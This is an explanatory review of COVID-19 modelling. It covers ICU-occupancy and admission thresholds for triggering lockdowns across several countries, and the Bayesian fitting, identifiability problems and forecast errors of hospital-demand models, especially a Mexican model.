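In a paper dated 5 March 2020 for SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis (2020) at Imperial College London compared measures that would begin once a county had diagnosed a certain number of ICU cases in a week. In *Report 9*, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team simulated a policy in which social distancing and school closure began whenever hospitals in Great Britain reported more than 100 new ICU cases in a week, and stopped when the weekly number fell below 50. With an R0 of 2.2, these restrictions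 were in force about two-thirds of the time.

Simple algebra gives that share. Over a full cycle infections return to their starting level, so the growth between lockdowns must equal the decline during them. If infections grow at a rate g without restrictions and fall at a rate d with them,

share of time in lockdown = g / (g + d)

Spending two-thirds of the time in lockdown means that infections grew twice as fast between lockdowns as they fell during them. As long as few people become immune, this share does not depend on the intensive care threshold that triggers a lockdown, so a lower threshold means fewer patients for the same total time in lockdown.

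### Why occupancy overshoots the threshold

Based on the averages in EpiBeds, patients enter intensive care about 13 days after infection, so nearly everyone who will need an ICU bed in the two weeks after the trigger has already caught the virus. Suppose a region has 200 ICU beds for COVID-19 patients, infections grow at 0.05 per day, a lockdown takes 14 days to affect ICU admissions, and the mean stay is 12 days.

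1. On day 0, occupancy reaches a threshold of 100 beds and the government imposes a lockdown. About 13 patients enter intensive care that day.
2. Infections fall, but ICU admissions keep growing by 5% a day.
3. By day 14, admissions have reached 27 a day. Occupancy has grown by a factor of exp(0.05 × 14) = 2.01, to 201 beds, one more than the region has.
4. About 17 patients now leave each day. Occupancy starts to fall at once only if the lockdown has cut admissions below 17 a day, a reduction of more than 37%. After a weaker lockdown it goes on rising.

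The highest safe threshold is therefore

threshold = capacity × exp(−growth rate × lag)

This gives a threshold of half of capacity in the example. If the government takes another week to act, the lag is 21 days and the threshold has to fall to 35%. A threshold of 60% with a 14-day lag is low enough only if occupancy takes at least 19 days to double.

*Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation* (Runge, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) tested ICU occupancy thresholds for imposing restrictions in Chicago. It used a stochastic compartmental model, in which chance affects how many people move between compartments, and assumed 516 ICU beds for COVID-19 patients. Occupancy peaked about 12 days after restrictions began, whatever the threshold. In the faster-growing of the two scenarios, imposing restrictions at 60% of capacity and cutting transmission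 by 80% still left a 37% chance of running out of beds. Acting seven days late raised that chance to 97%, and stricter measures could not make up for the delay. For a 25% risk of running out, the threshold had to be between 40% and 60% of capacity, depending on the scenario.

### A trigger for each UK region

Keeling and colleagues lifted all restrictions in their model on 7 May 2020 and reimposed them in any of the ten regions where more than 45 people per million were in intensive care, equivalent to 3,000 beds across the UK. Each region relaxed restrictions again when its ICU occupancy had declined. Because lockdowns took a long time to affect occupancy, regions switched infrequently between imposing and lifting restrictions. The regional waves gradually became smaller and less synchronised, and the modelled epidemic reached low levels in mid-2021.

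By the end of 2022, this policy had led to 155,000 deaths (106,000 to 187,000), 280,000 ICU bed-days and 242 days of lockdown per person (121 to 347). Compared with a lockdown until the end of 2020 followed by complete release, it resulted in 43,000 fewer deaths, 41% fewer ICU bed-days and somewhat less time in lockdown. Locking down only the over-60s resulted in fewer deaths but used more ICU beds.

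Keeling and colleagues conclude that the trigger ensures the protection of the health service, which seems too strong. The 3,000 beds are 60% of the roughly 5,000 surge beds assumed in *Report 9*, and after a complete release, infections double much faster than every 19 days. The first regional waves would probably have exceeded that capacity.

But there is a good case for regional triggers. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* simulated a single trigger for England, based on daily cases. Two short lockdowns, totalling 19 days, prevented a second national peak but not a regional outbreak in Leicester. *MEmilio* (2026), which describes a simulation package of that name, modelled Germany district by district. Local measures that lasted 14 days after cases passed a threshold reduced infections and severe illness about as much as less targeted measures, while allowing 31% more contacts.

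### Triggers in France, Germany and Italy

The room that the threshold must leave also depends on the other patients in intensive care. In *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios*, McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021) projected ICU demand in France, Germany and Italy from 25 October 2020 to 1 March 2021. They fitted an age-structured SEIR model to deaths and ran each scenario 100 times. Simulated lockdowns began when COVID-19 patients needed one-fifth, one-quarter, one-third or one-half of all ICU beds, and lasted between two and six weeks. They lowered Rt either to the country's lowest value in the spring (0.58 in France, 0.35 in Germany and 0.6 in Italy) or only to 0.8. Afterwards, Rt returned to its October level.

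The table gives the median largest shortage of beds with four-week lockdowns as strong as those in the spring.

| | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU beds before the pandemic | 10,640 | 28,403 | 5,200 |
| Share normally used by other patients | 87% | 79% | 48% |
| Shortage without a lockdown | 10,869 | 30,850 | 14,402 |
| Trigger at one-fifth of beds | 1,217 | 1,081 | 0 |
| Trigger at one-quarter | 1,771 | 2,749 | 0 |
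| Trigger at one-third | 2,808 | 5,491 | 0 |
| Trigger at one-half | 4,741 | 10,805 | 889 |

The second row explains most of the differences. In France, 87% of beds were already in use and 13% were free, so even a trigger at one-fifth came after the last bed had filled. Italy had 52% free and ran short only with the highest trigger. Peak COVID-19 demand, calculated by adding the shortages to the free beds, was only about 15% to 40% above the trigger, which suggests that infections were growing more slowly than in the worked example.

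Weaker lockdowns hardly deepened the shortages but made them last longer. In France, with the lowest trigger, the median time without enough beds rose from 45 to 72 days. Changing the length of each lockdown also had little effect on the largest shortage. In Italy, two-week lockdowns were too short to bring demand back below the trigger, so another lockdown soon followed.

Hospitals can also free beds by cancelling planned operations, which McCabe and colleagues represented as a 30% cut in the number of other patients. In France this frees about 2,800 beds, well short of the 4,741 needed at the peak, and it falls short in Germany and Italy too. McCabe and colleagues nevertheless say it would on average cover the shortages, even with the highest trigger.

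Lockdowns on fixed dates from early November reduced shortages about as much as lockdowns triggered by an ICU threshold, with slightly more time in lockdown. Actual ICU demand up to the end of December fell within the range of the scenarios, but no government followed a fixed threshold, so this agreement supports the model more than the threshold policy.

### Admissions or occupancy?

A government may want to try milder measures first and keep lockdown for an emergency. Tran Kiem, Crépey and colleagues (2021), in *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound*, worked out how long France could wait before locking down. In their compartmental model, a second wave with no new restrictions needs 593 ICU beds per million people at its peak if the reproduction number starts at 1.9, and 113 if it starts at 1.4. France had 77 per million before the pandemic and about twice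 that after the emergency expansion of spring 2020. The team set a target of 62 per million, or 4,000 beds nationally, to leave 1,000 for other patients. France could stay within that target without a lockdown if the reproduction number was below 1.2.

For faster waves, they calculated the latest safe moment to lock down. If hospital admissions are doubling every 10 days, that moment comes when 29 to 30 ICU beds per million are occupied, or when 3.2 to 3.3 patients per million enter intensive care each day. After the lockdown, occupancy still doubles before it peaks, much as in the worked example. The corresponding triggers for all hospital admissions ranged more widely, from 19 to 30 per million, because nobody knew what share of hospital patients would need intensive care. The ICU triggers have narrower ranges because ICU figures already reflect that share.

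Daily ICU admissions are the more convenient of the two ICU signals because one threshold works for a wider range of growth rates. The table shows this for the region with 200 beds, a 14-day lag and exponentially distributed stays averaging 12 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Latest trigger, occupied ICU beds | Latest trigger, ICU admissions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 3.4-fold | 59 | 10 |
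| 14 days | 2-fold | 100 | 13 |
| 20 days | 1.6-fold | 123 | 15 |

Faster growth causes a larger overshoot, so both triggers have to be lower. It also means that fewer beds are in use for a given number of daily admissions, as the bed formula showed, so the occupancy trigger has to fall further than the admissions trigger. Tran Kiem and colleagues found that the admissions trigger changes even less with the growth rate. For a target of 60 beds per million, it rises only from 2.9 to 3.6 as the doubling time goes from 8 to 20 days.

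The admissions trigger is sensitive to how long patients stay in intensive care. France began its second lockdown on 30 October 2020, when 5.9 patients per million were entering intensive care each day and hospital admissions were doubling every 13 days. The model gives a peak of 75 ICU beds per million if the average stay is 11.6 days and 90 if it is 14.6. The actual peak was 76. Tran Kiem and colleagues call the agreement excellent, but their main analysis assumed the spring value of 17.6 days, and their table of triggers implies a peak of about 100 for a stay that long. A planner using the spring value would have locked down earlier than necessary.

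Locking down early also shortened the lockdown. With a doubling time of 10 days, ICU admissions took 43 days to return to their May 2020 level when the target was 40 beds per million, and 59 days when it was 180.

### The staged alert system in Austin

Austin, Texas, based its policy on all hospital admissions. On 13 May 2020, a task force of scientists, health officials, hospitals and politicians introduced a staged alert system for the metropolitan area, which has about 2.2 million people. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes the forecasts that accompanied the system. According to a commentary on that work, *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, admissions tracked hospital and ICU bed use over the following week or two much better than case counts did.

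*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early policy design with two states, locked down and relaxed. A lockdown begins when the seven-day average of daily admissions passes 80. It ends when the average is back below 80 and COVID-19 patients fill less than 60% of the hospital beds set aside for them. The admissions threshold rises to 215 from October 2020. The policy required 135 days of lockdown up to September 2021, including those in spring 2020.

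It also led to about 2,900 deaths, compared with 81 under a permanent lockdown. Without any further lockdown there were nearly 3,000, not counting people who would die for lack of care. The trigger keeps hospitals within capacity but does little to reduce how many people catch the virus. By October 2021, 79% of the population had been infected. A lower trigger of 50 admissions a day would have added more than 150 days of lockdown, because the epidemic in this scenario ends through immunity from infection, and slowing infections delays that immunity.

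In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) extended the design to four stages, which were blue, yellow, orange and red. Their thresholds are averages of 10, 20 and 120 hospital admissions a day, and each stage lasts at least two weeks. To set the thresholds, they weighted a day in each stage ten times as heavily as a day in the stage below. They then searched by computer for the thresholds that gave the lowest weighted total of days while keeping at least 95% of 300 simulations within 331 ICU beds. Finally, they compared several rules in new simulations of the year from October 2020.

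| Rule | Chance of running out of ICU beds | Median days in red stage |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, hospital admissions | 2.7% | 14 |
| Two stages, hospital admissions | 1.7% | 65 |
| French thresholds, ICU occupancy | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard thresholds, new cases | 0% | 42 |

The French rule, which the national government used for its regions, reaches its highest level at 60% ICU occupancy. It did worse than the four-stage rule in both columns because infections are higher by the time a late lockdown begins. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using occupancy instead of admissions, because Yang and colleagues optimised the admissions thresholds for Austin but left the French ones unchanged. A lower occupancy threshold would have avoided some of the shortages.

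In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU beds for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. The modellers lowered the thresholds for the alert system's orange and red stages. The city moved to red on 23 December, and ICU occupancy peaked 20 days later at just below 200. By late March, Travis County, which includes Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Differences in age, income and behaviour could explain some of the gap.

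### Repeated lockdowns, falling compliance and staff

One objection to trigger policies is that repeatedly lifting and reimposing restrictions is an expensive way to control an epidemic. Müller, Sartori and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions*. They assume that cutting transmission by a fraction M costs M/(1 − M) per day, so each further cut costs more than the last. If R0 is 2, a steady cut of 50% holds infections level at a cost of 1 per day. Alternating equal periods of 20% and 80% cuts also holds them roughly level, but costs an average of (0.25 + 4)/2, or about 2.1, per day. They find that steady measures are best for a severe disease with a constant R0. With a seasonal virus, they find that governments should tighten restrictions before the winter wave rather than in response to it.

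They acknowledge that governments tended to react rather than act early because preventive measures are hard to explain and people tire of them. Austin's leaders had the same concern, and announced the lower thresholds only once admissions were rising, to avoid undermining public trust.

Intermediate levels of restriction reduce the swings. Rinaldi, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiological model based periodic intervention policies for COVID-19 mitigation*, simulated a UK policy that chose among six levels every two weeks to keep COVID-19 hospital patients below 20,000. From October 2020 to June 2021, the simulated policy reduced the number of hospital patients by 58% on average per month. That result is optimistic because the team fitted the model to the same months and assumed that each level would have its intended effect. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control,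 with application to COVID-19* (2025) proposes updating the ICU thresholds for four levels of restriction whenever new data arrive.

No threshold works if people stop complying. In Runge and colleagues' faster scenario, a 20% cut in transmission left Rt at about 1.03, and average peak demand exceeded capacity even with the lowest trigger. Duque and colleagues allowed for some fatigue by assuming that a second lockdown would cut transmission by 90%, compared with 95% for the first. Their results depended far more on how well vulnerable people could isolate. When isolation cut these people's risk by 80% instead of 95%, the first trigger had to drop from 80 admissions a day to 30, time in lockdown rose from 135 to 346 days and deaths more than doubled. Behaviour can also help, as in Chicago, where Rt began falling before the stay-at-home order of 20 November 2020.

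A further objection is that hospitals run out of nurses before they run out of beds. McCabe and colleagues found the opposite in all three countries, but their calculation treats every full-time nurse and doctor who isn't off sick as on duty day and night. (This assumption exactly reproduces their figure for France, a shortage of 941 doctors.) A week has 168 hours and a full-time French employee works 35, so keeping one nurse on duty around the clock takes nearly five nurses. With that correction, and the paper's ratio of one nurse to 2.5 beds, France could have staffed only about 5,500 of its 10,640 beds. This estimate is too low, since more than 9,000 beds were in use in a normal year, presumably many of them with fewer nurses per patient. But the correction makes it hard to rely on the finding that beds were the tightest limit. Yang and colleagues report that trained staff were the main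 constraint in American surges.

Planners can deal with this by counting only staffed beds as capacity, as Runge and colleagues did, and recalculating the threshold when that number changes. In Chicago, the number of ICU beds available for COVID-19 patients ranged from 407 to 744. A threshold of 310 beds is 60% of the 516 the team assumed, but 76% of 407.

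## Fitting the models to data

To set a lockdown threshold or project a second wave, a modeller needs a transmission rate, a length of stay and a dozen other values. Some come from clinical records, and the modeller has to estimate the rest by adjusting them until the model's output resembles the daily counts.

The Mexican hospital model by Capistran and colleagues is worth following in detail because the team documented each step and ran into most of the known problems. They applied the model to more than 70 metropolitan areas and all 32 states, and Mexican health authorities used the results.

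### Fixed and estimated values

The model has the usual susceptible and latent compartments, then splits infected people into two groups. A share f develop symptoms bad enough to go to a hospital, while the others have mild symptoms or none and recover at home. Doctors admit some of the first group to a ward, and some of those patients move on to intensive care, where they either die or recover enough to return to a ward. Most compartments consist of several stages, so the lengths of stay are not exponentially distributed.

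*Forecasting hospital demand during COVID-19 pandemic outbreaks* (Capistrán, Capella and Christen, preprint, June 2020) took the model's clinical values from published studies and from the records of IMSS, the Mexican social security institute.

| Fixed value | |
|---|---|
| Latent period | 5 days |
| Infectious period, mild cases | 7 days |
| Symptoms to hospital visit | 4 days |
| Ward stay without intensive care | 12 days |
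| Ward stay before intensive care | 2 days |
| Stay in intensive care | 10 days, then one critical day |
| Ward stay after intensive care | 4 days |
| Admissions who need intensive care | 25% |
| ICU patients who die | 50% |

The only values left to estimate were the transmission rate before and after each change in restrictions and the number of people in each of the three infected compartments at the start. The published version also estimates the size of the population taking part in the outbreak.

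Modellers fix the clinical values partly because they can't estimate them from case counts. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) proved in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that, for an SEIR model fitted to the number of infectious people, swapping the latent and infectious periods can give exactly the same curve, with different starting conditions. They generated data with a latent period of 3.3 days and an infectious period of 10, then ran a standard fitting routine from a million different starting guesses. About 80% of the runs ended at the swapped values. In this example, the swapped solution requires the number of susceptible people to be more than twice the total population, so a modeller could reject it, but only if she knew what share of infections the counts included.

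### From daily counts to plausible parameter sets

Bayesian fitting produces a large collection of parameter sets, each of them compatible with the data. The Mexican team went through these steps:

1. They stated how plausible each value was before seeing the data. This is the prior distribution. For the first transmission rate, 95% of it lies between 0.14 and 7.1 per day, which rules out very little.
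2. They chose one set of values and solved the equations, which gives the expected number of hospital cases and deaths on each day. They multiplied these by assumed reporting rates of 85% for cases and 95% for deaths.
3. They calculated the likelihood, which is the probability of the actual counts if that set of values were correct.
4. They multiplied the prior by the likelihood. After rescaling, this gives the posterior distribution, or how plausible each set is in light of the data.
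5. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that visits each set in proportion to its posterior probability. In the preprint, 200,000 steps took half an hour and left 1,000 to 1,500 effectively independent sets.
6. They ran the model forward from every one of these sets. On each future date, the middle 80% of the results forms the prediction interval.

The team warned that even the run with the highest posterior probability does not describe the outbreak well on its own. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the estimated values. All the runs use the same fixed values, so if the true ICU stay is 14 days instead of the assumed 10, every run is wrong in the same direction.

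### Poisson and negative binomial errors

Step 3 needs an assumption about how much daily counts vary around the expected number. The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a hospital expects 100 cases a day, the standard deviation is 10, and 95% of days should have between about 80 and 120 cases.

Real counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, because whole families fall ill together and laboratories report fewer results at weekends and then catch up. A modeller who assumes Poisson errors mistakes much of this extra variation for information about the epidemic.

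Suppose cases average 100 a day over two weeks, and one parameter set predicts 100 a day while another predicts 110. With Poisson errors, the likelihood of the first set is about 700 times that of the second, so the fit gives the second almost no weight. If the true standard deviation of the daily counts is 30, the ratio is only about 2, and the forecast should include both sets. The variance is then nine times the Poisson variance, so the Poisson fit gives intervals about a third as wide as they should be.

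The negative binomial distribution has room for the extra scatter. Capistran and colleagues set its variance to

variance = θ1 × mean + θ2 × mean²

The preprint uses θ1 = 2 for both series, with θ2 = 1 for cases and 0.5 for deaths. At a mean of 100 cases, the standard deviation is therefore 101, and a daily count anywhere from about 2 to 370 would be unremarkable. This allows so much variation that two weeks of data would barely distinguish an expected 100 cases a day from 110, so the intervals are more likely to be too wide than too narrow.

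*Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) also uses the negative binomial for COVID-19 hospital admissions in Switzerland. But neither distribution accounts for errors that persist from day to day. The likelihood used for Mexico treats each day's deviation from the curve as independent of the previous day's. If people start meeting more and the model doesn't allow for it, the counts stay above the curve for weeks, and even a negative binomial interval can be too narrow.

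### Reporting delays

The most recent counts are always incomplete, because some patients who have already fallen ill are not yet in the records. If the modeller does not correct for this delay, the epidemic appears to be slowing down.

In Mexico, most people who were tested were tested on arrival at a hospital. By early May 2020 the country had carried out 0.69 tests per 1,000 people, 1/55 of the OECD average, according to *Projected impact of COVID-19 mitigation strategies on hospital services*. Confirmed cases were therefore a poor count of infections but a fairly consistent count of people sick enough to seek hospital care, the count needed to fit the model.

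The records gave the date each patient's symptoms began. Capistran and colleagues discarded the last 11 days of data as incomplete and added 4 days to the remaining dates to approximate the date of admission. Every forecast therefore started from information at least a week old. With data up to 9 July, for example, the last patients they kept fell ill on 28 June and were counted as admissions on 2 July.

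Using a fixed cut of 11 days assumes that delays are similar everywhere. Gutiérrez, Rubli and Tavares, in *Delays in Death Reports and their Implications*, found that delays in reporting deaths were longer in Mexico than in England, varied more from place to place, and grew more as the number of deaths increased. The cut is therefore most likely to be too short in a badly hit city when deaths are highest, which is when a false sign of improvement does the most damage. The Swiss study instead used nowcasting, which keeps the recent days and uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come.

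Delays in reporting can make events appear in the wrong order. In Spain, reported daily deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, but officially reported active cases peaked 22 days later, according to *Reporting delays*. Active cases are those not yet recorded as recovered or dead, so late reports of recovery keep the number high long after new infections have started to fall.

### The effective population size

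A lockdown divides a city into people who still meet others and people who hardly do. Capistran and colleagues represented this by letting the virus circulate in only part of the population. They called this part the effective population size:

N_eff = ω × N

N is the population of the city and ω is a fraction between 0 and 1. When people relax distancing, separate groups come into contact again and ω increases. The team let ω change at each relaxation but required each new value to be larger than the last, so in this model a new lockdown can't isolate anyone again.

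Hospital data cannot determine ω. Dividing the SEIR equations by N_eff turns every compartment into a share of the effective population, and N_eff disappears from them. It returns only when the modeller converts shares back into patients:

hospital visits per day = N_eff × f × (share of N_eff leaving the latent stage that day, shifted by the delay to hospital)

Halving N_eff and doubling f leaves the number of visits exactly the same if mild and severe cases are equally infectious for equally long. In the Mexican model they are not, but a small change in the transmission rate can make up for most of the difference. The team's simulations confirmed that different combinations of N_eff and f can produce nearly the same number of visits.

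In a city of 20 million people, there can be at most 1 million severe infections if everyone takes part in the outbreak (ω = 1) and 5% of infections are severe. The maximum is the same if only one person in eight takes part (ω = 0.125) and 40% of infections are severe. Hospitals would see the same number of patients each day in both cases. But in the first case nearly everyone may have had the virus by the end of the wave, whereas in the second it hasn't reached 17.5 million people, who can all be infected after the lockdown. Capistran and colleagues point out that this difference matters greatly to a government about to reopen, and that only an antibody survey of the general population could reveal it.

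Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen showed that when the share of infections that are reported is unknown, a modeller can't identify the transmission rate or the number of susceptible people. The modeller can still identify Rt, because it depends on how the curve of reported cases bends and not on how many infections each case represents.

### Why the peak is so hard to see coming

Before the first peak, the data cannot determine even the product ω × f. Suppose that R0 is 2.6 and that the outbreak could cause at most either 1 million or 2 million severe infections. After 10,000 severe infections, Rt has fallen to 2.57 in the first case and 2.59 in the second. No real data set is good enough to tell these apart. The size of the population affects the curve noticeably only when susceptible people start to run out.

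In April 2020 the Mexican team had to guess ω and f. They looked at countries that had already passed their peak and chose ω = 1 and f = 0.05, which caused some controversy in the Mexican press. After the peak, they fixed f at 0.4 and estimated ω. The most probable values of ω × f for Mexico City and Cancún lay between 0.04 and 0.12, and the team considered their original product of 0.05 confirmed. At 0.12, however, the outbreak can cause more than twice as many severe infections as at 0.05.

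In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to simulated epidemics, using longer and longer stretches of data. In a growth-curve model, the final size of the epidemic was the least certain value until the data extended past the peak, when its uncertainty dropped sharply. With short stretches of data, a narrow uncertainty interval could miss the true value.

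Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, explain why R0 is uncertain too. Early growth depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so raising both by the same amount hardly changes the early curve but changes their ratio, which is R0. They simulated 1,000 data sets from an epidemic with an R0 of 3, each running up to the peak, and got R0 estimates from 1.88 to 5.01. The noise they added was larger than the actual number of new infections for more than the first 80 days, so data from a good surveillance system should give a narrower range.

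Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast the turning point of an epidemic under lockdown. Their model has an extra compartment for people in confinement, who enter it at rate q and leave it at rate p. In the long run, infections fall only if

R0 × p/(p + q) < 1

A lockdown bends the curve downwards at first whether or not it meets this condition. If it doesn't, infections later resume exponential growth at a slower rate. Near the threshold, tiny changes in p and q determine whether growth resumes, and the same early data fit both outcomes.

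The team fitted the model to active cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020. The fit was close, but only 26% of the plausible parameter sets led to a peak. Active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't make the 26% wrong, because the government changed the conditions on 30 March by closing all non-essential businesses. Even with data up to 9 May, after the peak, the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months.

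Castro and colleagues argue that better data would not solve the problem, because they found a similar spread of forecasts with error-free artificial data. In principle, perfect data and the right equations determine the parameters, so that spread presumably comes from a fitting method that allows for errors even when there are none. Their choice of data also made the Spanish forecast harder than necessary, because active cases were one of the last series to show that infections were falling. Daily deaths peaked on 1 April, and deaths follow infection by about three weeks, so new infections had probably been falling since mid-March. They are still right that when Rt is close to 1, a modeller can honestly give only the probability of a peak.

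### Dating relaxations by Rt

Capistran and colleagues needed the date of each relaxation so that ω could grow at that point. Official dates were not enough because, in a country with large income differences, many people could not afford to stay at home until the government let them leave.

The team looked for the relaxation dates in the data. In a model with constant parameters, the number of susceptible people only falls, and Rt falls with it. If the Rt estimated from cases reaches a low point and then rises, either the transmission rate or the number of people taking part in the epidemic must have changed. The team therefore treated these local minima as relaxation days. For Cancún they chose two, at least three weeks apart.

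In many cities, the first relaxation day was around 10 May 2020, Mother's Day in Mexico, when families traditionally gather. This was three weeks before the national lockdown ended. The second came four to eight days after the official reopening on 1 June. The timing of the first suggests a link to Mother's Day gatherings, but a dip in Rt can't show that they caused the change, since people may have been growing tired of the lockdown anyway.

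The method is also slow to detect changes in transmission. By the model's averages, someone infected on 10 May falls ill on 15 May. The method discards the last 11 days of data, so that person enters the usable data on 26 May, and it takes more days to be sure that Rt has changed direction. A forecast from the middle of May could not have included the effect of the Mother's Day relaxation.

The team considered it impractical with their software to estimate the number and dates of the relaxations along with everything else. They report that moving the dates somewhat made little difference to the results.

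### Does a second wave need a larger population?

Capistran and colleagues state that models of this type can produce only a single wave, even if the transmission rate changes, and that a second wave therefore requires a larger effective population. *Estimating the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions and vaccination* (2021), which describes another Mexican model with an effective population, also states that such models predict a single wave.

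This is true only if the parameters stay constant. Keeling and colleagues and Prem and colleagues obtained second waves in populations of fixed size by raising contact alone. So did *Forecast Analysis of the COVID-19 Incidence in Lebanon* (2021), which simulated a full lockdown from day 10 and the reopening of restaurants and nightclubs on day 100, after which infections rose again even though people kept wearing masks.

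A model can also explain the effect of an event like Mother's Day without a lasting change in population. *Modelling epidemics* (2021) describes a model of Mexico City in which mobility increases tenfold for three days. If this happens close to the peak, infections plateau for several weeks. The model correctly predicted that infections in the city would peak towards the end of May and then level off for a long time.

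The claim makes more sense given the Mexican team's explanation of the first wave. If infections fell because the virus had spread through an effective population of 2.5 million, then with an R0 of 3, only 6% of those people would still be susceptible. The transmission rate would have to rise more than fivefold to start another wave among them, so new people would have to join the effective population. The hospital counts also fit another explanation, that infections fell because people had fewer contacts. In that case, restoring those contacts would be enough to start another wave.

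Some evidence supports the idea that lockdown separated groups of people. *Spatial scales of COVID-19 transmission in Mexico* (2023) found that Mexico City became less important as a driver of the national epidemic after restrictions began, and that its results agree with models in which large cities reinfect smaller ones when lockdowns end. However, a modeller can represent this separation without changing the size of the population, by giving each city its own compartments and letting travellers carry the virus between them.

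When planning a reopening, a modeller can enter a higher contact level before the date and see what follows. But a new value of ω has to be estimated from the wave it is supposed to predict, and the data don't determine it until that wave nears its peak. Capistran and colleagues therefore forecast how a second wave will continue once it has begun, although they call this forecasting a lockdown-induced second wave.

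Most of the same team soon dropped the relaxation days. In *Bayesian sequential data assimilation for COVID-19 forecasting*, Daza-Torres, Capistrán and colleagues (2021) argue that fitting an entire epidemic stops being useful after several months, because data more than a month old have little bearing on the present. Their method refits the model every week to about five weeks of data, starts from the state the previous forecast predicted, and lets both the transmission rate and ω drift. It still can't separate the two until infections are near or past a local peak. The first forecast for Mexico City, with data up to 12 April 2020, was much too high, but later forecasts were closer.

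### Overestimating on purpose

Capistran and colleagues tested 45-day forecasts, each based on 45 days of data, in the 32 largest Mexican cities. The forecasts gave a valid upper bound on demand for hospital beds in 28 cities (87.5%) and for ICU beds in 24 (75%). Every forecast was ready before occupancy peaked.

The bounds held as often as they did partly because the team deliberately chose lengths of stay that would make the forecasts too high. They write that they could have picked more accurate values. But they had seen hospitals in Italy and Spain under intense pressure in spring 2020, and they argue that an underestimate leads to poor planning and a shortage of beds, while a sensible upper bound is useful to the people in charge.

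A shortage of ICU beds does more harm than a surplus, but a surplus is also harmful because hospitals reserve beds by postponing other patients' operations and moving staff. An upper bound is easy to get right if it can be set at any height. A forecast of a million beds for every city would have scored 100%, which is why proper scoring rules also penalise forecasts that are too high.

A hidden margin also makes the prediction interval hard to interpret. A health official who reads of a 10% chance of needing more than 500 beds can't tell how much of the 500 reflects the epidemic and how much reflects the team's caution. If she then adds her own safety margin, she counts the same risk twice. The team could have published its best estimate with an interval that included no extra margin, and advised hospitals to plan for the upper end. This would give the same protection and let those who fund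 the beds decide how large the margin should be.

The margin also failed to protect against the most dangerous errors. In a quarter of the cities, ICU demand exceeded the bound despite the inflated stays. Assuming longer stays raises the forecast by a limited factor, whereas an unexpected rise in transmission makes demand grow exponentially.

Some of the overestimate may have been unintentional. In the preprint's model, as in Plötzke and colleagues', patients die only in intensive care. With the preprint's values, 12.5% of admissions end in death, compared with about 36% in England's first wave. If the share in Mexico was similar to England's, the model could match the number of deaths only by putting too many patients in intensive care.

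Comparing the forecasts with occupied beds may make them look less accurate than they were. *Transmission dynamics and forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic in Mexico, March-December 2020* notes that no Mexican state reported more than about 80% of its ICU beds or 95% of its hospital beds in use. It also cites an estimate of 139,151 excess deaths due to COVID-19 by 26 September 2020, while the official count almost four weeks later was only about 86,000. Many of the people missing from that count must have died without a test, and some without reaching a hospital. Those who never reached a hospital needed beds they didn't occupy, so demand for beds exceeded occupancy.

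## How errors in the parameters become errors in bed demand

A safety margin like the one in the Mexican forecasts can cover an error of limited size. But if a forecast has the wrong growth rate for infections, its error increases every day and eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

### Errors that scale and errors that compound

Early in a wave, daily hospital admissions are roughly a product:

admissions on day t = daily infections at the start × share admitted × exp(growth rate × t)

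The delay between infection and admission shifts this curve without changing its shape. If a modeller sets the share admitted 30% too high, the forecast is 30% too high both next week and in three months. But the growth rate is in the exponent, so an error of ε per day multiplies the forecast by exp(ε × t) after t days.

| Days ahead | Share admitted 30% too high | Growth rate 0.01 a day too high | Growth rate 0.01 a day too low |
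|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | +30% | +32% | −24% |
| 56 | +30% | +75% | −43% |
| 90 | +30% | +146% | −59% |

An error of 0.01 a day in the growth rate is small. With a 3-day latent period and a 5-day infectious period, it corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in Rt. If R0 is 3 and 93% of people are susceptible, it also corresponds to an error of three or four percentage points in the contact level. The contact survey by Jarvis and colleagues left a range for Rt about five times as wide as the 0.1 error. An error of 0.01 a day adds 146% to forecast bed demand in one direction and removes 59% in the other, so a prediction interval for beds should extend further above the central estimate than below it.

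Davies and colleagues' model had a scaling error in autumn 2020. It accurately forecast hospital admissions and bed occupancy in England but overestimated ICU occupancy, because the share of hospital patients who went to intensive care fell sharply after mid-September. The error affected only the ICU forecast, and updating that share would have corrected it.

*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* describes a forecast for Massachusetts in which an error in the growth rate compounded. On 3 January 2022 the state was recording about 18,000 cases a day, four times as many as three weeks earlier. The forecast, made that day, had a median of 83,520 cases a day for 31 January, and the lower bound of its 80% prediction interval was 52,472. Cases peaked five days later, and on 31 January there were 4,726. The forecast had overestimated the average growth rate by about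 0.10 a day, which over 28 days compounded into an 18-fold overestimate of daily cases.

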